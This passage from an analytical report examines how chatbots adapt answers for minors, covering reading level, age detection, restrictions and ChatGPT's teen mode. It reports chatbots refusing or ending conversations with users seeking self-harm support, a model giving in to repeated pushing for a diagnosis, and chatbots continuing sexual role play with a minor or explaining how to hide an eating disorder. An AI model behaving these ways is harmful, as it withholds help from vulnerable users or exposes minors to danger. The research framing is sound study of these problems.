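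The rewording experiment supports the third premise only for a program that rewrites a finished suggestion. A chatbot that knows the user is a teenager before it answers may change much more than the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions about quitting smoking on behalf of 12 invented users aged 16 to 68. Every model named prescription medicines less often to the 16-year-olds than to older users. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. It seldom named them even to a 16-year-old who said they volunteered at a clinic and knew the clinical literature.

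The invented users also differed in smoking history, so age may not explain the whole gap. Some of the gap may be appropriate, because the US regulator has not approved these medicines for adolescents. But a developer who asked only for age-appropriate wording could also get these omissions.

Yousefi and colleagues also wrote and tested a system prompt that set a "factual floor", a list of core facts that every user should receive when relevant, but left the model free to vary vocabulary, tone and examples. The gap between age groups in how often models named the medicines shrank to 10 percentage points or less in all six models. Five of the six also covered more of the core facts overall, though one gain was too small to be significant. Grok 4.3 covered fewer because its answers shrank to less than half their previous length. A developer would therefore need to test the prompt on each model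 and adjust the list wherever medical guidance differs for minors.

### When simplifying for everyone beats flagging minors

Suppose for now that users' ratings are all that matters. Let q be the share of users who are minors, g the average gain to a minor from simpler wording, and l the average loss to an adult. An age-detection system flags a share t of the minors (its detection rate) and wrongly flags a share f of the adults (its false positive rate). The average change in rating per user is then:

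simplify for everyone: qg − (1 − q)l

simplify for flagged users: tqg − f(1 − q)l

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that simplifying for everyone is better when:

(1 − t)qg > (1 − f)(1 − q)l

The left side is the gain to minors whom the system misses, and the right side is the loss to adults whom it correctly treats as adults. Dividing both sides by (1 − f)(1 − q) gives the break-even loss, which is the largest average loss to adults at which simplifying for everyone is no worse.

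The rewording raised adolescents' helpfulness ratings by about 0.4 points, so g = 0.4. Suppose the system correctly identifies 88% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors. Minors made up 31% of the people in the Mental Health America age table, but their share of a general chatbot's users may be much smaller, such as 10%.

| Share of users who are minors | Break-even loss per adult | Adults needed to detect a loss that small |
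|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.02 points | About 110,000 |
| 10% | 0.006 points | About 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that ratings vary as much as they did in the study and that the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The rewording experiment had only 760 adults and could not rule out a loss of 0.13 points. That is about six times the break-even loss at a 31% share and more than 20 times the break-even loss at a 10% share.

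The break-even losses are small because a system that catches 88% of minors misses few, so simplifying for everyone would help few more. If the system caught only half of them, the break-even loss at a 31% share would be about 0.09 points. If simpler wording does adults no harm on average, simplifying for everyone is better than relying on detection unless detection is perfect.

Adults' average loss could plausibly be close to zero, because some adults would probably gain. In the trial by Guidroz and colleagues, adults understood simplified passages slightly better than the originals. If the 27% of adults with low literacy gained as much as adolescents did, the other adults could lose up to 0.15 points each before the average for all adults fell. Nobody has measured the effect separately in those two groups.

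The formula counts a point equally whether it goes to a minor or an adult. A prioritarian who thought the minors were badly off enough to count their gains double would accept twice as large a loss to adults. The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of age detection, including lost privacy, which affect every user. Including them favours simplifying the wording for everyone, unless the company already estimates ages for another purpose.

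### Age as a statistical proxy

A rule that sets wording by age uses age, which is easy to record, as a statistical proxy for reading ability. The fairness objection is that the rule treats people according to the average of their group. For example, a 16-year-old who reads at university level gets simpler text because other 16-year-olds need it.

An age rule excludes adults with little schooling who need the easier text now, and the arguments for such rules don't help them. Defenders can argue that the law often treats people differently by age, and that being under 18 is temporary. Everyone who reaches adulthood has been on both sides of the rule, which isn't true of rules based on sex or ethnicity.

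A proxy such as age is also easier to justify when the trait it stands for is hard to measure. A minimum voting age is defensible partly because the state has no cheap and fair test of political judgement. A chatbot has less need for a proxy, because it can offer an easier version of its answer and see whether the user wants it.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that process speech, treats simpler answers for children as legitimate because children's cognitive development differs from adults'. It defines no special answers for elderly speakers because that would require assumptions about their abilities that may be stereotypes. By that reasoning, simpler wording is easier to defend for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old, whose reading may differ little from an 18-year-old's.

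### How well models hit a reading level

Any of the four policies can fail if the model does not write at the reading level the developer or user wants. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, asked 25 models to answer health questions at grade 6 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, a readability measure based on sentence length and syllables. GPT-4.1's answers averaged between grades 3.7 and 4.7 depending on the type of question, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averaged between 7.7 and 9.4. In a further test with four models, requests for a higher grade tended to produce harder text, but the answers still fell below the target, and the gap was largest at college level.

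The models were also poor at judging reading level. They recognised middle-school text fairly well but usually failed to recognise high-school or college text. They also had trouble telling which questions needed advanced medical knowledge, so a developer could not rely on them to choose the right level for a question.

One method of training models to write more simply reduced the average grade level of their answers by 41% and the share of medical terms by 73%, but the answers often contained less of the information needed to answer a multiple-choice question on the same topic. For example, an answer about cholesterol drugs still mentioned statins but no longer named the other types.

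Models released later in 2025 still had trouble producing several distinct levels. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others to answer 98 scientific questions in five versions each, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most reliable at increasing jargon, but it did so at every step for only 46% of the questions. Random changes would produce an increase at every step about 6% of the time, so the model was following the instruction, but not reliably. Results were similar when the audiences ranged from a child to an expert.

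The difficulty of a model's wording can also drift during a conversation. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025), models acting as tutors were told to write for beginner, intermediate or advanced learners. Their Spanish became harder as the simulated chats went on, and the differences between levels shrank. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated conversations with children. Stating the child's age improved the answers overall, but did not significantly slow their decline in quality from one turn to the next.

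A developer can reduce these errors by measuring each draft and having the model revise it until it meets the target. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proposes combining several readability measures with a separate check on meaning, so that a model cannot reach the target by deleting content.

### Matching the user's own writing

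Models already match their users' language to some extent. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that, in real conversations, models adapted to users more than users adapted to models. An explicit policy of matching the user's language would avoid any judgement about age, but people can usually read harder text than they type. For example, a chatbot that matched the reading level of an adult's message "I'm worthless" would answer at the reading level of a 7-year-old.

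A poorly written question can also lead to a worse answer. *Lost in Translation* tested 34 models on writing tasks, using the same requests written in English at different levels of fluency. Improving one aspect of a request, such as its organisation, by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Each effect is small, but a person who writes poorly in a second language may score low on several aspects. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, found that second-language English and typing errors together generally reduced models' performance more than either did alone.

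A user's writing style can also lead a model to make assumptions unrelated to reading ability. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that the complexity of models' replies changed with phrasing associated with women or with men, and the complexity of the request did not appear to explain the change. A system that matches a user's style could therefore give two equally good readers different levels of text.

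Asking users about their background avoids guessing it from their writing style, but models may read too much into the answer. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), GPT's explanations of medical diagnoses rose from about a grade 8 to a grade 11 reading level as the patient's stated education increased. Even the easiest versions were above the sixth-grade level that Qiu and colleagues treated as broadly accessible. In the smoking study, five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer core facts than novices. Claude Sonnet gave a lung specialist who wanted to quit only two of the seven core facts, but gave a 16-year-old novice three.

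### Letting the reader choose

Panigrahi and August also gave 16 people, most of them academics, a chatbot with a slider for the complexity of its answers. Thirteen liked the flexibility. With an ordinary chatbot, seven typed the level they wanted into their messages. Ten wanted the slider's levels to be more distinct, which fits the models' difficulty in separating them. The researchers note that the right level depends on what a person needs at that moment, and that even a professor may want a simple definition of a term in their own field. A model could not infer that need from the person's age or writing style.

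The weakness of offering a choice is that many people never use it. On the Mental Health America site, only 39% of participants who could ask for more specific suggestions did so. The default therefore matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one user in ten is a minor, and that simpler wording raises ratings by 0.4 points for all minors and 27% of adults but lowers them by either 0.1 or 0.2 points for the other adults. Suppose also that 39% of the people who would benefit from switching do so when they have the option, and that age detection works as well as in the earlier calculation.

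| Policy | Average change per user if other adults lose 0.1 | If they lose 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple wording for everyone | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Simple wording for flagged minors | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Original wording, with an option to simplify | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Simple wording, with an option to see the original | +0.10 | +0.06 |

Simple wording with a link to the original does best in both columns, although in the second it does only slightly better than the opposite default. The result would change if simpler wording helped fewer adults or if the rewrites lost important content. The 39% figure also comes from a different option and from users of all ages. A distressed adolescent may be less likely than other users to look for a setting, which is a reason to make the easier version the default and put the link to the original beside the answer.

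## Changing what minors are told

A protective restriction is a change in a model's answers or actions because the user appears to be a minor. The model may leave out a fact, refuse a request or add advice to tell a parent. Unlike simplification, a restriction changes an answer's meaning on purpose. If an adult is mistaken for a minor, a restriction may therefore keep them from learning what they wanted to know, while simpler wording would not.

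A restriction reserved for minors should also benefit them in a way it would not benefit adults. One way to check is to imagine the same conversation with a 19-year-old. Refusing sexual role play protects a 15-year-old in a way that most 19-year-olds don't need. Refusing to explain how to hide self-harm would protect both, so a chatbot can refuse everyone without knowing their ages.

### What a prompt for teenagers changes

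The most detailed evidence comes from Mock and colleagues, whose prompt for teenage users cut chatbots' failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Twelve clinicians helped design their benchmark, SAFE-Teen, which has 106 scenarios in 983 versions. Versions of the same scenario differ only in how the teenager behaves, such as whether they accept a suggestion to talk to a parent. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the conversations against 22 criteria. Nine criteria forbid something, such as diagnosing an illness, eleven require a response, such as checking for suicidal intent, and two do both.

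Pooling the published results for all 18 chatbots gives these failure rates:

| Area | Criteria | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute harm and safeguarding | 14 | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Medical and therapeutic boundaries | 6 | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| AI identity and relationships | 2 | 51.8% | 14.3% |

A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of it, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to the risk in a single conversation. The failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% in conversations where the teenager accepted an offer of help.

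The prompt helped much more with some problems than others. Failures fell sharply on romantic or sexual boundaries (from 26% to 5%) and on help with substance misuse (from 56% to 22%), as they did on emotional dependence. But chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk as often with the prompt as without it, and they still failed to respond properly to recent self-harm in about 75% of cases.

The wording of the prompt may explain this. Besides discouraging emotional dependence, it included instructions to avoid romantic role play, refuse harmful requests, encourage support from other people, and send anyone in immediate danger to emergency help. The biggest improvements were in behaviour these instructions cover. Mock and colleagues do not list diagnosis among the instructions, and chatbots with the prompt still failed the criterion on mental health diagnosis 60% of the time.

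This suggests that the instructions had a larger effect than the stated age, but separating the two effects would require a follow-up with two more groups, one given only the age and one given only the instructions.

Adults might benefit from the same instructions. A lonely 30-year-old can become dependent on a chatbot, and few of the 22 criteria would be out of place in a conversation with an adult. The clearest exception is the ban on romantic and sexual relationships. The choice of model matters as much as the prompt. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time, less often than 15 of the other 17 chatbots did with it.

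Even when the prompt reduced failures, many answers were still not fully adequate. On emotional dependence, the share of partly adequate responses rose from 42% to 67% with the prompt, and only about 18% fully met the criterion. Across the chatbots, pushing back also raised failures on mental health diagnosis, by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and 9.9 points with it. In one conversation without the prompt, a simulated 16-year-old had nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them, and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this was post-traumatic stress disorder. The chatbot first declined to diagnose and suggested how to raise the subject with a therapist, but after several more requests it told the teenager that the disorder was likely.

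Clinicians found the simulated teenager realistic, but no adolescents checked its messages. The automated judge usually agreed with the clinicians on whether a criterion applied, but agreed somewhat less often on whether a reply met it. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, for example about how far a chatbot should probe for danger when probing might introduce new worries. A limitation that matters more for restrictions is that the simulated teenager kept talking whatever the chatbot did, while a real one who feels dismissed can close the app. The benchmark therefore can't measure how many teenagers a cautious answer would drive away.

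### Whether models respond to age or to alarming words

KIDBench, the benchmark in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, comes closer to testing age alone. It tested 13 models under three conditions on 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitability for a child's understanding.

| Condition | What the model received | Average gain |
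|---|---|---|
| No cue | "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" | |
| Implied age | The same question, after a remark about a school friend's drawing | 0.89 |
| Stated age | The original question, with a system prompt giving the child's age as 7 to 11 | 1.67 |

The stated-age prompt contained no safety instructions, so a model can respond to age alone. However, the scores combine protective changes with easier wording and a kinder tone, and all three improved. Low scores without an age cue also don't prove poor understanding, since an adult could have asked many of the same questions. The middle condition is more informative because it gave models enough information to infer that they were answering a child. Their scores improved only about half as much as when the age was stated. The share of answers with factual errors also rose from 3.4% to 7.6%.

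These were young children, and age may affect answers to adolescents differently. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teen, then made 43 requests about drugs, alcohol or sex and 75 for film and television recommendations. All six gave unsuitable answers more often to the recommendation requests, although for one model the difference could have been due to chance. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to the requests about drugs, alcohol or sex, but 80% of its recommendations were unsuitable, often because they included titles rated for adults.

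The researchers then changed one word in each recommendation request, asking for "explicit" or "naughty" series instead of "engaging" ones. The share of unsuitable answers fell in five of the models, by as much as 57 percentage points, mostly because the models refused. In Gemini 3 Flash, the share rose by almost 60 points.

Asking for an explicit film differs from asking for an engaging one, so some change in the answers is reasonable. But the user was a teen in both cases, and a model that accounted for age would have avoided adult titles even when the request didn't contain the warning word. The standard was strict for older teenagers, since American cinemas admit 17-year-olds to R-rated films, but one of the models showed the same pattern when the user's age was given as 13.

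Misra and colleagues also took two models and copied the internal representation of the changed word from one version of a request into the other. Doing this in the early layers, which mostly process words and short phrases, was enough to shift the answers towards those for the version the representation came from. The models were therefore responding at least partly to the word itself.

A similar pattern appears in the reasoning text that nine of the chatbots in SAFE-Teen produced before replying. When a teenager's first message contained a warning sign that clinicians had flagged, the reasoning treated it as a safety concern 69% of the time. In another 30% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the sign without connecting it to any risk. Once the teenager had disclosed the problem in full, the reasoning identified the safety concern 89% of the time.

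Models adjust to a stated age, especially in how they explain things and offer support. What they withhold depends heavily on whether the request contains an alarming word. This protects adolescents poorly, because a teenager who hints at suicide may get too little attention, and one who mentions self-harm openly may get a refusal.

### Refusals that cut off help

Some restrictions address real dangers. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers, includes a report of a chatbot that told a child how to hide an eating disorder. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which analyses teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots, includes an account of a chatbot that continued unwanted sexual role play after the user said they were underage.

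The same two studies describe what teenagers lose when a company restricts or removes a service. One teenager wrote that an app had helped with their mental health, but "now I cannot use it because I am still a minor". Others felt that rules aimed at sexual content had also taken away comfort and creative writing. On the Reddit forums, 40% of teenagers' accounts mentioned benefits, compared with only 4% of parents', so a company that consults only parents may underestimate what teenagers would lose. However, people who post about these apps are not typical users, and the difference may be smaller among families in general.

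The most relevant interviews are in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues, 2026), with 21 people aged 14 to 18 who had recently injured themselves without intending to die. Several found chatbots useful for working out what they felt or for asking embarrassing questions, including one who asked about her skin. She had also tried therapy chatbots that would not discuss self-injury at all, and said, "sometimes I need to talk about it." Others got replies but found them generic. One who wanted specific advice at a very difficult moment was told to confide in a friend or keep a journal.

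Participants also objected to people treating self-injury as a suicide attempt. Some described self-injury as a way to avoid doing something worse. The adolescents complained mainly about conversations that ended, so a chatbot can still check for suicidal intent after recent self-harm, as SAFE-Teen's clinicians wanted, if it asks directly about suicidal thoughts and then carries on talking about the self-injury.

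Adults describe refusals in similar terms. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who had used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The examples came from news stories and online complaints, which probably made refusals look worse than they usually are.

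In the interviews, users said a refusal could feel like rejection by something that had been supporting them. Several professionals feared that a depressed person would take it as proof that nobody wanted to help. Yet professionals generally supported sending people in crisis to human care, and one user who had been angry about such a referral later decided the chatbot had been right. Both groups wanted chatbots to ask what a person meant before refusing. One professional said clinicians assess suicide risk in steps, asking whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out and intends to act.

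*PsychoSafe* (2026) proposes that refusals be clear but supportive and include a short calming or self-help step, a referral and a supportive closing line. The referral may be the weakest part. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, nobody has studied whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. In interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis, none reported using a crisis line that a chatbot had suggested.

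The same review found no research that followed young people over time to see how chatbot conversations affected their risk of suicide or their use of treatment. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, found a similar gap across 100 studies of young people and AI. Researchers had proposed many protections but built few of them and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured technical performance instead of harm. Interviews show that refusals can hurt, and benchmarks show that permissive answers can be dangerous, but neither shows which does more harm overall.

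### Blocked information on sexual health and identity

A rule against sexual content can cover very different requests. A 15-year-old loses little if a model refuses erotic role play, but refusing to explain emergency contraception could lead to a pregnancy, because the pills work only within a few days of sex. A teenager wondering whether they are gay may have a less urgent question but no safe way to ask it at home. Models that respond to particular words are likely to confuse these requests because they share vocabulary.

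There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Only one criterion in SAFE-Teen concerns sexual health, and it covers time-sensitive needs. KIDBench includes sexual content, but for children under 12, who need a different kind of answer. Researchers could usefully test this by asking chatbots ordinary questions about contraception, infections, sexual orientation and gender identity, once with a stated age of 15 and once with 25. Clinicians could then judge which omissions from the answers given to the younger user were justified.

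In the closest comparison, the smoking study by Yousefi and colleagues, models named prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds than to older users. Medical guidance may justify some of that gap, but it gives no reason to omit that condoms reduce the risk of infection. If models omit facts like this as readily as they omit the medicines, teenagers would lose information without gaining any protection.

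### When teenagers expect a parent to be told

A chatbot can respond to danger only if the user reveals it, and many young people don't. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 39% of young people who had thought about suicide in the past year had not told their mental health professional. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* cites research in which 35% to 43% of young people who had harmed themselves or thought about doing so had never told a parent.

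Fear of parents finding out is one reason minors hold back. Participants interviewed by Ramirez and colleagues knew that a therapist might have to report self-harm, and some avoided the subject or lied on questionnaires. In *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, adolescents said they held back partly because they did not know what doctors had to tell parents. But *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors* lists many other reasons that a promise of secrecy would not remove, including shame, doubts about treatment and a belief that the thoughts would pass.

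A simple model shows how much deterrence would outweigh the benefit of telling a parent. Let b be the benefit to an adolescent of the chatbot's own response, a the extra benefit when a parent finds out, and d the share of adolescents who would stop confiding in the chatbot if it might tell a parent. Telling parents does more good when:

(1 − d)(a + b) > b, which is the same as d < a / (a + b)

If a parent's involvement helps as much as the chatbot's response, telling parents is better unless more than half of adolescents stop confiding in the chatbot. If it helps only a quarter as much, that threshold falls to 20%. The threshold is high for an adolescent at immediate risk of suicide, because a parent in the house can do far more than a chatbot alone. It is low for an adolescent who is sad after an argument. This calculation counts adolescents who keep quiet as getting no help from anyone,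 which overstates the loss for those who would talk to a friend instead.

Telling a parent can also do harm. *Care pathways following disclosure of adolescent non-suicidal self-injury* reports that some adolescents took their parents' fear and confusion as blame or rejection, and went back to hiding the self-injury. In other cases, a parent may be the source of the harm. In a sample of 65 KIDBench answers about harm that a parent or relative might be causing, a quarter recommended telling a parent or family member without specifying which one, and fewer than a third explicitly named an adult outside the situation. "Tell a parent" is therefore unsafe as a fixed line in a prompt.

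The experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) wanted a chatbot to notify parents about explicit self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but not about ordinary sadness or loneliness. Many of the adolescents Ramirez and colleagues interviewed would probably object to including self-harm. The interviewers used a narrower rule. Each minor named a trusted adult, and the interviewers explained beforehand that they would contact that person if there were signs of suicide risk. They did not require parents' permission, because that would have excluded adolescents who had not told their parents. Like the interviewers, a chatbot that passes on warnings could explain, before a teenager confides in it, when it does so.

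### The argument from capacity

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which covers everyone under 18, gives children a right to protection and, in Article 13, a right to seek and receive information. *Observational research with adolescents* explains that Article 5 calls for parents' guidance to be consistent with the child's "evolving capacities" and that Article 12 gives a child's views more weight as the child matures. In General Comment 25 (2021), the UN committee responsible for the convention applies these rights online. It accepts controls on harmful content but warns against using them to restrict children's access to information. The convention binds governments rather than companies, and the United States has not ratified it, so most chatbot developers' reasons to follow it are mainly moral.

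English law offers a more practical test, called Gillick competence, which comes from a 1985 court case about contraception. A child under 16 can consent to a treatment if they understand well enough what it involves. The test applies to a particular child and decision, so a 14-year-old might be competent to accept contraception but not to refuse an operation. A chatbot cannot assess a child as a doctor can, but it usually provides information rather than treatment, which should require less understanding.

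Psychologists have found that the ability to reason matures before self-control. *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* assessed 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at about 16, but psychosocial maturity, which includes restraining impulses, did so only after 18. The researchers conclude that the law can reasonably set a lower age for decisions that depend on calm reasoning than for those people tend to make in the heat of the moment.

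The age at which people can reason well enough also depends on the decision and the person. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* puts it at about 11 for taking part in medical research, where children usually have time to think and can talk to their parents. By contrast, *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Adolescence* found that impulsive choices were most common at 14 and 15 and declined by 17. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, which followed 141 young people between the ages of 11 and 18, describes substantial variation in how fast they matured.

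These findings support an argument for answering adolescents' questions, which has four premises:

1. A person who can understand information about their own health has a strong claim to it.
2. Adolescents can understand it.
3. They can cope with it in the state they are in when they ask.
4. Withholding it would not prevent more harm than it causes.

### The same question at 13 and at 17

A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old might each ask a chatbot, "Why do I feel calmer after I cut myself, and how do I stop?"

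The first premise applies to both the 13-year-old and the 17-year-old, since the convention sets no minimum age for the right to information. The 17-year-old's own view of what they need carries more weight, and the 13-year-old's parents have a stronger claim to be involved. These differences affect whom the chatbot should encourage each of them to talk to, but they are a weak reason to leave the question unanswered.

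On the second premise, the 17-year-old can probably reason about the answer as well as an adult. The average 13-year-old cannot yet reason as well as an adult in general, but this answer is not very demanding. A 13-year-old can understand that pain may distract from a strong feeling, that the relief is brief, and that other things can help an urge pass. Simpler wording would help, but the answer need not leave out any facts.

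The third premise is doubtful for both of them, because someone who asks this may be very upset. At 13, self-control is still developing and impulsive choices are becoming more common. The 17-year-old has not reached adult levels of self-control either, and neither have many 19-year-olds. If poor self-control justified withholding an answer, it would justify withholding it from young adults too. Poor self-control is a better reason to look for signs of distress in each conversation than to set a rule at 18.

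The fourth premise depends on what the chatbot would withhold. Neither user could easily use an explanation of why cutting brings relief to hurt themselves, but a description of methods could be dangerous within minutes. An explanation might make self-injury seem normal to a child who has never tried it, which is a reason not to volunteer one, but these two users already injure themselves and want to stop. A refusal would probably be worse for the 13-year-old, since a younger child has fewer ways to find help without a parent.

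| Part of the answer | For the 13-year-old | For the 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Why cutting can bring brief relief | Include, in easy words | Include |
| Ways to get through an urge, and when a wound needs a doctor | Include | Include |
| A direct question about suicidal thoughts | Include | Include |
| Methods of self-harm or ways to hide it | Leave out | Leave out |
| Whom to tell | A safe adult, with help in choosing one and deciding what to say | Someone they trust, such as a parent, or a doctor or counsellor they could see alone |

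Only the last row differs in substance, and even there the chatbot could ask who the user feels safe talking to instead of relying on age. An adult who asked the same question should get almost the same answer as the 17-year-old, including the refusal to describe methods.

Age would matter more if either of them said they had a plan to kill themselves. The chatbot should urge anyone in that position to contact emergency help and stay near another person. A minor usually also has an adult with a legal duty to protect them, which strengthens the case for telling that adult, even against the minor's wishes. The case is stronger at 13 than at 17, and at either age it depends on the adult being safe to tell.

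## Teen versions of deployed chatbots

Companies whose chatbots attract minors have responded in three ways. Some have added a teen mode, which keeps minors in the ordinary chatbot but adds instructions, filters and features to their accounts. Some have built a separate app for minors, as YouTube did with YouTube Kids. Others have barred minors altogether.

ChatGPT for Teens, the teen mode OpenAI launched in August 2026, is the most informative case because testers happened to run the same prompts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports their results. ChatGPT is also the chatbot American minors know best, since 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds named it in the Common Sense Media census, far more than named any other.

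### What OpenAI's rules ask for

In December 2025 OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sums these up as four commitments: the model should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults, and set clear expectations. It should also take extra care over self-harm, sexual role play, graphic content, drugs, dangerous activities, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

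The 2026 update covers the chatbot's relationship with the user in more detail. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The revised rules also forbid first-person sexual or violent role play, even when it is not graphic.

The table sorts the main features by the kind of change they make.

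| Feature | What it does | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on sensitive topics | Limit what ChatGPT will describe or act out, and point the user to offline help | Content |
| No romantic language or claimed feelings | Keeps ChatGPT from presenting itself as a partner or a person | Content |
| Study Mode | Gives hints, questions and knowledge checks in place of a finished answer | Content, usually with a way to get the answer anyway |
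| Study Hours and Quiet Hours | Start new chats in Study Mode, or close ChatGPT, at set times | Product |
| Reminders | Suggest a break, or a check for private details before uploading an image | Product |
| Parental alerts | Tell a linked parent about a serious safety concern | Product |

None of these features simplifies the chatbot's wording. The closest is a set of quizzes and diagrams for schoolwork. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements mentions a reading level. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* summarised the 2025 principles as having the chatbot tailor its language to teenagers, but that could equally mean a friendlier tone or shorter words. A developer might even avoid simplifying in order to follow the rule against condescension. OpenAI's teen mode therefore does not clearly attempt easier wording, the one change for which there is trial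 evidence in adolescents.

### Shorter replies that are harder to read

The Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran about 2,000 prompts on teenage accounts between mid-July and mid-August 2026 and about 2,000 more between late August and late September. After the launch, replies were about half as long. They were also harder to read on an identical set of mental health prompts, where the average Flesch–Kincaid grade rose from 8.1 to 9.7 and the share of replies at ninth grade or above rose from 35% to 64%.

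The Flesch–Kincaid formula helps to show where the increase came from:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Words of three or more syllables rose from 9% to 12% of the text. If each extra long word had two more syllables than the word it replaced, the increase would add 0.03 × 2 × 11.8, or about 0.7 of a grade. Longer sentences or more two-syllable words must account for the other 0.9.

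Some of the long words were clinical. In a conversation about symptoms of psychosis, ChatGPT told the tester that a symptom "needs prompt in-person assessment". "A doctor should see you in person soon" gives the same advice and lowers the clause's reading grade from about 7.6 to 2.3. The average reply after the launch was at nearly a tenth-grade level, which was probably too hard for many 13-year-olds, and fear may make reading harder than usual.

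The testers found no difference in language, complexity or topic between ChatGPT's answers to a 13-year-old and to a 17-year-old. The younger group may need more care. Earlier Common Sense Media research, which CBS News reported, found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. The Institute wants OpenAI to match the reading level to the age on the account. That would help a typical 13-year-old, but making answers easier to read for everyone by default would also help adults who read poorly.

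A simpler style could also conflict with the rules against acting like a friend. In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker count colloquial phrases such as "Sure thing!" among the features that make a chatbot seem human. In the trial by Sharma and colleagues, the reworded suggestions were both simpler and more casual, and nobody knows which change adolescents liked. The conflict would arise only if they liked the casual tone, because OpenAI could not copy it fully without making ChatGPT sound more like a friend.

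### Crisis answers before and after the launch

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
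| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The Institute's headline finding that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted referrals is correct, but the previous version missed 23%. If each prompt counts once, the difference is about six prompts, which chance could easily produce. The falls in mentions of hotlines and professionals, and the rise in mentions of trusted adults, are slightly larger than chance alone would usually produce. Many of the prompts came in sequences within one conversation, so all these figures are less certain than they would be from 201 separate tests.

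Results also differed widely between topics, which the averages don't show. For depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% afterwards. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering some resource stayed at 88%. For drug use, the share naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed one.

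ChatGPT seems to have moved from recommending services towards recommending people, such as parents. That may be an improvement for a teenager with low mood and kind parents, but it is worse for one whose parents are the problem. Nobody has studied whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend, so losing a hotline number may matter less than it appears to, except in an emergency.

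ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, nearly every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question, usually to check the user's safety, such as whether the user felt faint or had chest pain. Afterwards, 13% of replies did. One tester described a cut so deep that its edges would not stay closed, and ChatGPT did not ask whether she was safe. Clinicians assess suicide risk step by step, which a chatbot that only gives advice cannot do. The drop in questions could be a side effect of a rule against encouraging dependence, because questions prompt users to send another message, although the replies still often ended with offers to keep talking.

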